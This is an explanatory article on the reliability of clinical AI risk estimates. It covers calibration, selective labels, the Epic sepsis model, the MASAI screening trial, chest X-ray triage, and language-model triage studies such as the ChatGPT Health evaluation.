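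These error rates resemble a false omission rate, since a model that is 98% sure a patient has no heart attack is in effect estimating a 2% risk of one. Jev's confident answers had an average probability of 98.2%, and 98.3% of them were correct. Another model, Solar Decide, had almost the same average probability, 97.9%, but only 89.2% of its confident answers were correct. Its stated risk of error was about 2%, but its actual risk was about 11%, so a rule such as "accept any answer above 90%" would accept several times as many errors from Solar Decide as from Jev.

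Freyer and colleagues also ran each model three times. Jev chose the same answer every time on 98% of questions, but all four of its probabilities stayed the same across runs on only 45%. Between two runs, the probability of its chosen answer changed by about 1.5 percentage points on average. A change of that size hardly matters for an answer at 95%, but it would be three times as large as an estimate of 0.5%, although probabilities that close to zero may vary less.

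These exam results don't give an error rate for patients, because each question has one correct answer, which is always among the options, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training. Jev did much worse on a more realistic task.

### A calibrated estimate can ignore the patient

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev and four general-purpose language models on CARE-Bench, a set of reconstructed cases in which information about a patient arrives in stages. At each stage, the model assigns probabilities to four actions: asking for more information, recommending self-care, recommending non-urgent care and recommending urgent care. The main test had 135 such decisions from 62 cases, and the researchers switched off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning.

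The same version of Jev whose confident exam answers were reliable had an ECE of 0.226 here. The language models' ECEs ranged from 0.133 for DeepSeek Flash to 0.317 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the best ECE, 0.009, came from a baseline that used no information about the patient. It always gave each of the four actions a probability equal to how often that action had been correct in a separate set of 609 decisions: 27% for more information, 18% for self-care, 36% for non-urgent care and 19% for urgent care.

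The baseline assigned the same probabilities to every case. It always chose non-urgent care, with a probability of 36.5%, and non-urgent care was the reference answer in 35.6% of the test decisions. Its ECE is therefore only 0.9 percentage points, even though it gives someone with crushing chest pain the same 19% probability of needing urgent care as someone with a mild cold.

You et al. used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all four actions. Lower scores are better, and giving each action 25% scores 0.75. The baseline did only slightly better, at 0.730. Jev scored 0.610, and three of the four language models also beat the baseline. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.793, which is worse than giving every action the same probability.

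Lee and colleagues' results contain a similar contrast. A small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, had an ECE of only 0.02 for deaths in hospital, compared with 0.29 for MedJev, but its AUROC was 0.711 against MedJev's 0.926. Someone choosing by calibration alone would pick Qwen3.5-2B, which was much worse at identifying the patients in danger.

Showing that a low estimate came from a well-calibrated model is a limited defense for a doctor who didn't act, because the estimate may be little more than the base rate and take no account of what the doctor could see and hear. A patient who is sweating and has pain spreading down one arm belongs to a higher-risk group, and a correct figure for all patients with chest pain doesn't excuse ignoring those signs.

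Good triage sometimes requires waiting for more information before giving an estimate. In 37 of the 135 decisions, the reference answer was to ask for more information. Jev and DeepSeek Flash each asked 3 times, Gemini 2.5 Flash never did, GPT Luna did 4 times and GPT Sol 10 times. In the other cases they recommended some form of care on incomplete information. Jev was much better at recognising urgent cases, getting 22 of 26 right, so its failure to ask questions would be easy to overlook in an overall score.

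The researchers then asked Jev separately whether there was enough information to recommend care. It now identified 36 of the 37 decisions that needed more information, but it also asked for more in over half of the 98 that didn't. Rewording the question changed 15 to 17 of the 135 answers, depending on the response format. The study took its reference answers from the benchmark and did not follow real patients, so it can't show how many would have been harmed. Still, the chest-pain case involves the same kind of failure, because the model gave 0.5% without an important piece of information, the troponin result.

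A language model's confidence figure should rise as relevant information arrives, but often it doesn't rise reliably. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of obtaining such a figure, revealing each patient's information in six steps from 1% to 100%. The methods were unstable, and some that did well on two datasets did poorly on the third. A method that looks up the symptoms expected for a diagnosis and checks which ones the patient has, lacks or has not yet mentioned worked better.

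### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a medical risk score in practice is a sepsis model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic records. The model scores patients' risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients, according to MedCity News (2021).

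Part of the discrepancy came from Epic's use of billing codes to identify sepsis cases. One of the researchers called this method imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model can appear to predict sepsis when it is partly detecting their suspicion. A low score from such a model is therefore a poor reason for a doctor not to suspect sepsis.

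Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different algorithm that hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems, all of which had done so. It was better than the first version at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's alert threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases:

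| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate among those analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC, second version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to flag 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis rate among unflagged patients | 2% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

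At these thresholds, a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites. The model missed 40% of sepsis cases at every site, even though sepsis rates among unflagged patients were low. The last row describes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers left these patients out because the model can't score them accurately without a blood count.

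The score is not an absolute probability, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, but its range of 0 to 100 makes it easy to mistake for a percentage. They tested the second version, without local fine-tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Clinicians couldn't see the scores, so the scores couldn't affect treatment.

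Among patients who stayed below Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, 1.5% had sepsis. The rate was 0.5% for those under 34 and 3.5% for those over 69, so the same "low" result left the older group with seven times the risk. The score added little for the younger patients. The model missed about two-thirds of their sepsis cases, and their risk was only 0.7% before scoring, so the 0.5% figure mostly reflects their age.

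Tuttle and colleagues also found that the usual way of testing such models overstates their accuracy. The model updates its score every 15 minutes. The usual test takes the highest score in the hours before sepsis began, or the highest of the entire stay for patients who never had sepsis, and it gave an AUROC of 0.86. When the researchers instead measured how well the recent scores at a given hour predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62. A doctor who sends a patient home at a particular hour depends on the accuracy of the scores available at that hour.

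### Which way the errors run, and what recalibration repairs

MedJev overestimated mortality. The ECG model's low estimates were too low, and so were those of the cardiovascular models that treated patients with incomplete follow-up as healthy. Most of the language models in one test also underestimated cardiovascular risk. Overestimates lead to unnecessary tests, but if an estimate is too low, it can make not acting seem justified when it isn't.

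Moving a model to a place where the condition is more common tends to make its estimates too low. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model for Dutch general practices. Researchers also tested it on 440 patients at a teaching hospital, 37% of whom had sepsis. Sepsis was 1.4 or 1.5 times as common as predicted, depending on the version of the model. The model still ranked patients well, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.84.

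If the condition looks the same in both places and only the base rate differs, the correction is simple. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the correct odds for a patient are:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

When the base rate rises from 5% to 20%, as it does between the two hospitals in the earlier example, every patient's odds rise by a factor of 4.75, so an estimate of 0.5% should become 2.3%.

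Estimates can also be too extreme, with the low ones too low and the high ones too high. These errors can cancel out in the average. The method that Lee and colleagues used, *Platt scaling*, can correct both the overall level and the spread:

log(new odds) = *a* + *b* × log(old odds)

Here *a* shifts all the estimates up or down, and a value of *b* below 1 pulls them towards 50%. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.8, an estimate of 50% stays the same but 0.5% becomes 1.4%. A doctor who acts only on low estimates would be exposed to all of that error, even though the average estimate over all patients might be correct.

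Fitting *a* and *b* on a few patients can be enough to lower the ECE. With 50 local patients with known outcomes, Lee and colleagues reduced MedJev's ECE for mortality from 0.286 to about 0.03. But telling every patient that their risk of death was zero would have given an ECE of 0.026, because 2.6% of them died. With 200 patients, the ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the predicted outcomes. Even the best result they report for mortality, 0.007, is an average gap of 0.7 percentage points between predicted and observed rates.

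A sample of this size can't validate estimates below 1%. Even if all 200 patients had low estimates and none had the condition, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1.5% for the true rate. At a death rate of 2.6%, 200 patients include about five deaths, and few of those are likely to be among the patients with the lowest estimates. Yet when a model's estimates run too high, many of its low estimates come from recalibration. Anyone who uses one of them to justify not acting is therefore relying on how well two numbers fitted to a few hundred patients describe the patients with the lowest estimates.

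Recalibrating on more of the hospital's patients doesn't remove every error. Platt scaling usually keeps patients in the same order of risk, so a patient whom the model wrongly ranked among the safest stays there. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* that rescaling alone can't correct errors caused by missing evidence. They also distinguish between uncertainty that arises because the symptoms fit several diagnoses, which calls for more tests, and uncertainty that arises because the model hasn't encountered such a patient, which calls for handing the decision to someone else. A single probability doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is present.

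A single correction for a whole hospital can also leave opposite errors in different groups, such as younger and older patients. A correction fitted to one task may fail on another. When Lee and colleagues adjusted MedJev using one set of exam questions, its ECE on a set of diagnostic cases rose from 0.071 to 0.112.

Calibration also changes over time, partly because people respond to the model. Clinicians who see a sepsis alert may order cultures and antibiotics they would otherwise have ordered later or not at all. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used, so the alerts could make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests the effect there was small, but the researchers say the problem has no standard solution.

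A hospital therefore needs recent results from its own patients. The review *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) calls for independent validation and calibration checks before routine use. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model. A doctor at one of them who cites a low score is relying on a model that did worse than its replacement at all four health systems where Wong and colleagues compared the two.

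## What outcome records and trials show about people left untested

Even recent results from a hospital's own patients can mislead if nobody tested the patients with low estimates. A heart attack that no test detects may never enter the hospital's records, because the patient may recover at home, go to a different hospital next time or die without anyone establishing the cause. In the data, that patient looks the same as someone who never had a heart attack. This is the selective labels problem, and it affects both model training and the studies that check the models.

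### How untested patients come to look safe

Suppose 10,000 people come to an emergency department in a year. The 2,000 with chest pain all get a test that finds every heart attack. The other 8,000 have vaguer complaints, such as nausea, and go untested. Eighty of the untested people are having a heart attack, but only 10 of them return to the same hospital and get a diagnosis there.

| | Chest pain, all tested | Nausea, none tested |
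|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Heart attacks | 200 | 80 |
| Heart attacks in the hospital's records | 200 | 10 |
| True risk | 10% | 1% |
| Risk according to the records | 10% | 0.13% |

A model trained on these records would estimate the nausea patients' risk at about 0.13%. That is below the 0.17% threshold in the earlier chest-pain example, so it would seem to justify not testing them, although their true risk is nearly six times the threshold. The estimate is low because doctors weren't testing these patients, and it would give doctors a reason to continue not testing them.

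Checking the model against the same records won't reveal the error. A calibration study would find 10 heart attacks among the 8,000 patients, just as the model predicted. If the model flags everyone with chest pain, it will also appear to catch 95% of heart attacks (200 of 210), but it actually catches 71% (200 of 280). Statisticians call this *verification bias*. A model looks more accurate than it is because the people it clears are the least likely to get the test that could prove it wrong. Spanish police face a similar problem with VioGén, which assesses the risk of repeat partner violence, because an attack the victim doesn't report can't count against a low rating.

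Leaving untested people out of the training data doesn't solve the problem and can cause the opposite error. Doctors decide whom to test partly based on things the records omit, such as how ill someone looks. Tested patients are therefore likely to be at higher risk than untested patients with the same records, so a model trained only on tested patients will tend to overestimate the risk for untested ones.

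### Heart-attack testing at an American hospital

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) gets around this by looking at what later happened to untested patients at a top-ranked American teaching hospital. The 2023 revision covers 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients between 2010 and 2015. It excludes people aged 80 or over and those with a poor prognosis, such as patients with advanced cancer.

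The two tests in this study are more drastic than the blood test in the chest-pain case. A stress test monitors the heart during exercise or under a drug with a similar effect, and costs thousands of dollars. In cardiac catheterisation, a cardiologist inserts an instrument into the coronary arteries to look for a blockage. This costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause kidney failure or a stroke. Doctors ordered at least one of these tests after 2.9% of visits. Of the patients tested, 14.6% then had a stent or bypass surgery, which counts as a positive result in the study.

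The researchers trained a machine-learning model on a random three-quarters of the patients to predict who would test positive. It used 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, including past diagnoses, laboratory results from the previous two years and the main symptom. They then applied the model to the remaining quarter. They used its estimates only to sort these patients into groups, and then looked at what had happened to each group, rather than assuming that the model was right whenever it disagreed with a doctor.

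Among patients whom doctors had tested, about 1% of the tenth with the lowest estimated risk tested positive, compared with 55% of the tenth with the highest. Mullainathan and Obermeyer converted these rates into a cost per year of life saved, assuming that treatment averts a quarter of the harm from a blockage. Tests on the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million per life-year, and tests on the highest-risk fifth cost $46,017. The average for all tests was $89,714 per life-year, but 62% of tests exceeded $150,000, a common limit for worthwhile care.

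This is good evidence for relying on some low estimates. Doctors had chosen these patients for testing, presumably because something seemed wrong, and hardly any of those with the lowest estimates had a blockage. But the result applies to tests that are expensive and sometimes dangerous. A troponin test is cheap and safe enough to be worth doing even when the patient's risk is much lower, so the 62% figure doesn't justify skipping one.

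### High-risk patients whom nobody tested

The same study also found that doctors failed to test some patients they should have tested. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the group with the highest estimated risk, but the model alone couldn't show that this was a mistake. Taken at face value, its estimates implied that testing the remaining high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors found in the hold-out group. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this implausibly large. The model was trained on tested patients, without the information that had reassured doctors about the others. Adding ECG recordings lowered the estimates for 97.5% of the patients who had them, including all of the highest-risk untested ones.

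So the researchers counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late-diagnosed heart attacks in the 30 days after each visit. They identified deaths from Social Security data, which include people who never returned to the hospital. They could count the other events only if the patient came back to the same health system, so the true rates of those events may be higher.

Among all untested patients, 1.1% had one of these events. Common clinical rules tell doctors to consider testing at a 2% risk, so testing everyone would not have made sense. But the rate was 15.6% in the highest-risk group of untested patients and 6.8% in the next group, which together made up only 0.9% of untested patients. The four highest-risk groups, which made up 6.9% of untested patients, all had rates above 2%.

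A doctor who suspects a heart attack would normally order at least an ECG and a troponin test, even for a patient too frail for surgery, because both are cheap and help to guide other care. Yet in the highest-risk quarter, 41.2% of patients had no stress test, catheterisation or troponin test, and 6.6% of these untested patients had an adverse event within 30 days. The missing troponin tests make it less likely that the doctors recognised the danger and decided the patients were too frail for treatment. These patients missed the same blood test as the patient in the chest-pain case, but their doctors made that decision without the model.

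Mullainathan and Obermeyer also looked for direct evidence that more testing would have helped. Some triage teams test more patients than others, and a patient's arrival time determines which team they see. On average, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better. But among the highest-risk fifth of patients, the death rate over the following year was about 2.5 percentage points lower for those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts than for those who arrived during the lowest-testing ones, a reduction of about a third.

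That effect is surprisingly large. A high-risk patient who arrived on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of being tested on the highest-testing shifts and 16.8% on the lowest-testing ones. Three extra tests per 100 patients could hardly prevent two or three deaths. The shifts may differ by more than this, since another calculation in the study puts the testing rate for these patients at 18.1% on average and 32.3% in the top quarter of shifts. Teams that test more may also give better care in other ways, although the researchers point out that generally better care should have helped lower-risk patients too. The adverse events among untested patients are stronger evidence.

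It is also unclear how many patients should have had a test but didn't. In 2021, Mullainathan and Obermeyer put the number at 61% of the number tested, but the 2023 revision gives a range of 15.6% to 99.5%, depending on the assumptions. They found both overtesting and undertesting again in 4.4 million visits by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. In those visits, 52.6% of tests were not worth their cost, and the number of missed tests was at least 17.9% of the number doctors ordered.

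This is partly because doctors use too simple a picture of risk. The model that best predicted their decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results needed 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain, so they were prone to overlook high-risk patients who lacked them.

An excuse based on a low estimate should therefore be judged against the decisions doctors make without a model, which are far from perfect. A model like this one could reduce both errors, but only if doctors act on its high estimates as well as its low ones. A hospital that used it only to cancel tests would save money but would not help the high-risk patients its doctors overlook.

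### Predictions that seem to come true

In that study, the model did not affect anyone's care. Once doctors act on a model's estimates, their decisions change the outcomes that researchers later use to check it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) that a model can then harm patients and appear more accurate as a result.

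Their main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live for at least six months. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so under the new rule they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the rule withholds it from the people it would have helped. With illustrative numbers, the effect could look like this:

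| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Alive at six months when everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 |
| Radiotherapy under the new rule | Yes | No |
| Alive at six months under the new rule | 60 | 20 |

Because of the rule, 20 patients lose their chance of living for six months. Yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown. Anyone who monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model was working better.

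A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But people often respond to poor calibration by recalibrating the model, which would then predict 20%. That prediction would be right for as long as nobody treated these patients. A doctor could then cite the 20% chance of survival to justify withholding radiotherapy, when the chance is that low only because doctors withhold it.

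Van Amsterdam and colleagues also considered a simple setting in which doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now treat only one of two groups. They proved that if the model is well calibrated both before and after the change, the treatment makes no difference to the patients whose care changed, so the model hasn't improved anyone's outcome.

A low estimate of *risk* has a different effect from a low estimate of survival. Suppose a hospital used to test everyone for heart attacks and now skips patients with low estimates. If this harms them, the low-risk group will have more bad outcomes than before, the difference between the groups will shrink and the AUROC will fall. The hospital could in principle detect the harm this way, but it has stopped testing the patients whose outcomes it needs to know. If it records as few of their heart attacks as in the nausea example, where 70 of the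 80 went unrecorded, the AUROC could stay high while patients come to harm.

A falling AUROC doesn't prove harm, because AUROC can also fall when a model helps patients. If doctors successfully treat the patients it identifies as high-risk, fewer of those patients have heart attacks, and the model's predictions look less accurate.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster-randomised trial*, in which researchers randomly choose which clinicians get access to the model, then compare outcomes for patients of clinicians with and without it. A hospital could also keep testing a random sample of patients with low estimates. If it tested one in 20, it would take 36,000 such patients to reach the 1,800 tests needed to put the risk under 0.17%, provided none of the tests revealed a miss.

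### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Some cancers missed at breast screening are found when they cause symptoms before the next round, whatever score the mammogram received. Doctors call a cancer diagnosed between a normal screening and the next round an *interval cancer*. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used the rate of these cancers to test whether a low AI score could justify less scrutiny. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

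Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. A trial there randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading, in which a commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. Women with low scores therefore missed the second reading, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

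*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the standard group, 61,248 compared with 109,692. Radiologists in the AI group still found more cancers at screening, 338 compared with 262.

Every participant had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The AI group had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women), and the standard group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000).

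To pass, the trial had to show that the AI group's interval-cancer rate was no more than 20% above the standard group's. A 20% increase would have meant about 19 extra interval cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the standard group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper limit was just below the permitted 1.20.

The MASAI trial passed partly because the AI group happened to have fewer interval cancers. With equal rates in the two groups and the same total number of cancers, the confidence interval would have run from about 0.74 to 1.35, and the trial would have failed. So MASAI is good evidence against a large increase in interval cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI support reduces them. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the study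 was too small to show superiority.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because participants were assigned randomly, both groups probably began with similar numbers of cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone undetected for at least two years under standard screening. Finding them early may save lives, though some might never have caused any harm. Two years of follow-up doesn't reveal every cancer that screening missed. This affects the trial's sensitivity figures, 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, because they count only cancers found at screening or in the following two years.

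MASAI tested the scores and the marks on the images together. The marks may have helped a single radiologist notice cancers that a second one would otherwise have caught. A clinic that drops the second reading without showing its radiologists the marks can't rely on the trial's result, and the result gives even less support to a clinic that drops both readings.

The result may not hold for other tools or places. Hall reports that the trial used one AI product, one manufacturer's mammography equipment and one round of screening at four Swedish sites, and had no data on race or ethnicity.

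A Norwegian study of a different AI system shows how much a tool's record can depend on which cancers researchers count. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that the 70% of mammograms with the lowest scores contained only 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening. The top tenth contained 93% of them, but that figure only measures how well the system finds cancers that radiologists had already found. The top tenth contained only 38% of the interval cancers, and the other 62% were in women with lower scores. Some of those tumours may have been invisible or absent at the time of the mammogram, in which case the system could not have detected them.

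### Normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

Some developers and hospitals want to let AI report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a *silent trial* of this idea, in which the AI analysed scans but had no influence on care. The trial ran for 12 months at five sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and included 63,083 scans. Radiologists still read every scan, so the researchers could compare the AI's results with the radiologists' reports.

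The AI classified 12,422 scans as normal. The radiologists' reports initially appeared to disagree about roughly 750 of these, but 412 of the apparent disagreements were errors by the software that had interpreted the reports. Experts reviewed the rest and identified 31 clinically significant misses, most of which involved subtle or overlapping lesions.

Storey and colleagues report a significant miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 of 63,083 scans. But the AI classified 50,661 of those scans as abnormal, and a radiologist would still have read them. For a patient whose scan the AI classifies as normal, the rate is 31 out of 12,422, or 0.25%, five times as high.

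The study's abstract mentions no safety margin set in advance. Such a margin commits researchers to a definition of failure before they know the result. Without one, people can call 31 misses few or many depending on whether they like the tool.

Two other studies show how much such figures can vary. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes results for the tool ChestLink. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) covers software that went beyond a silent trial and reported some scans from general practice as normal on its own. Radiologists audited the results.

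| | Scans called normal | Disagreements with radiologists | Clinically significant misses | Significant misses among scans called normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storey and colleagues | 12,422 | about 750, including labelling errors | 31 | 0.25% |
| ChestLink | 9,821 | 426 | 15 | 0.15% |
| NHS trusts, 2023 | about 935 | 36 | 0 | 0% |

The 2023 study also divides its errors by all the scans, for an error rate of 0.77%. About 4% of the scans that the software called normal had abnormalities, although the auditors considered none of them clinically significant. With no significant misses in about 935 scans, the rule of three allows a true rate of up to 0.3%, so the zero in the table is compatible with both of the other rates.

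The differences between the tools could also come from the experts who judged them, who may disagree about which abnormalities are clinically significant. These comparisons also treat the radiologist's opinion as correct, so an abnormality that both the AI and the radiologist missed counts as a success for the AI. Finding those cases requires following the patients for later diagnoses, as MASAI did. A hospital that wants to stop reading scans that the AI labels normal would need to check its chosen tool on its own patients, at the cut-off it plans to use.

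### What a trial of the skipped blood test would need

In large trials on emergency patients with suspected heart attacks, researchers withheld much less than the doctor in the chest-pain case did. One of these trials, PRESC1SE-MI, compared a standard three-hour pathway with one that uses two troponin measurements an hour apart, and covered 67,624 visits at 20 hospitals in 11 countries (Clinical Lab Products, 2026). EMJ's *Rapid Heart Attack Testing and ED Stay* (2026) describes the design as *stepped-wedge*, which means hospitals switch from the old pathway to the new one at different times, in random order.

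The faster pathway shortened the wait between two blood tests but didn't shorten patients' stay in the emergency department. Within 30 days, 1.1% of patients on the faster pathway had died or had a new heart attack, compared with 1.2% on the slower one. Patients on the faster pathway still had both tests, and doctors followed a fixed rule instead of an AI estimate.

Another trial, RAPIDxAI, did test an AI tool and used the cluster-randomised design that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. The European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* reports that it enrolled 14,131 patients. The tool helped doctors diagnose and manage patients who already had a raised troponin result. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024), these patients received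 evidence-based care more often, but their cardiovascular outcomes after six months were no better. The tool caused no increase in adverse events. Because these patients had already had a troponin test, the result can't justify skipping that test.

A trial of skipping the test would have to be very large. Suppose that 0.1% of patients with low estimates come to serious harm within 30 days when everyone gets the test, and that skipping it makes no difference. To have an even chance of ruling out a 20% increase in serious harm, the margin that MASAI used, the trial would need about 460 cases, and therefore about 460,000 patients. If the researchers instead set the margin at one extra case per 1,000 patients, they would need only about 15,000 patients for the same chance, but they would be treating any increase smaller than a doubling of the risk as acceptable.

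## Language models' estimates compared with their triage advice

Testing language models on written cases (*vignettes*) costs far less than testing them on patients, and researchers have used vignettes to study how the models handle emergencies. In these tests the model often gives advice, such as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", instead of a percentage. A patient who stays at home because of that advice, or a clinic that lets the patient wait, is relying on a decision that depends on both how likely an emergency is and how bad it would be to miss one.

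### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it from 9 to 11 January and published the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether someone had commented on how serious the symptoms were. Three doctors set the right answer on a four-step scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half the vignettes, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring steps.

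ChatGPT Health *under-triaged* 52% of the clear emergencies (33 of 64 responses), recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. All 64 responses came from two scenarios. The tool under-triaged 28 of 32 responses about an asthma attack that repeated inhaler use had not controlled, and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It under-triaged none of a further 128 responses about a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Including those would lower the rate to 17%. The study is a poor guide to how many emergencies the tool misses overall, but it shows that a tool can recognise textbook emergencies and still advise someone with worsening asthma to wait.

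Some of the wrong replies mentioned the warning sign. One described slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation but concluded that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure. A clinician who had read that reply would have little basis for claiming that it contained no sign of an emergency.

Comments from friends and family, which either played the symptoms down or raised a false alarm, also affected the advice. In vignettes with two acceptable answers, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a comment and 3.3% without. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) in a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes, and 4.5 from the raw counts. The odds ratio covers shifts in both directions, however, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant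 effect in clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, where the tool under-triaged 13.4% of those with a comment and 17.9% of those without. There is therefore little evidence here that such comments make the tool miss clear emergencies.

### The dispute over the exam format

The prompt told the tool to use only the information in the message, choose one of four letters, and answer even if it would normally ask questions first. According to Pulse, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that people don't typically use ChatGPT Health this way.

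Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera tested a similar objection in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026). They had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they ran five other models on 17 scenarios that language models had written under a clinician's direction. The models chose the right level of care in 63.6% of trials in the exam format and 70.1% when they replied freely to everyday messages. For an asthma attack described in lay language, correct answers rose from 12 of 25 to 20 of 25.

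The researchers then changed only the form of the answer in the asthma case. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 trials, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models were right in all 25 trials with both forms.

This shows that a forced choice can cause under-triage in some models. The team's results with Ramaswamy and colleagues' original prompts fit the objection less well. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 variants of the original asthma prompt, even though it had to choose a letter. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in only 7 of the 16, although it had chosen the right letter every time in the team's 25-trial comparison. On ketoacidosis, Claude Opus was right in all 8 variants without a comment from a friend or relative, but in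 only 1 of the 8 with one.

Removing the exam instructions from the original prompts didn't reliably help either. On one variant of the asthma prompt, two of the five models recommended emergency care in the exam format, but none did in either of two runs when the prompt contained only the patient's account. The samples are very small, but these runs are the closest the reply comes to repeating the original test.

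In a follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) ran all 60 original vignettes on three small open models and also found effects in both directions. With messages in everyday language, free-text answers raised accuracy by 17 percentage points for the smallest model and lowered it by 10 points for a larger model from the same family. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to identify emergencies from the models' internal activity. The classifiers achieved an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 under both formats using activity recorded while a model processed the case. The signal was weaker at the point where the model chose its answer letter. The models therefore contained information about urgency, and some of the errors probably arose in turning it into an answer.

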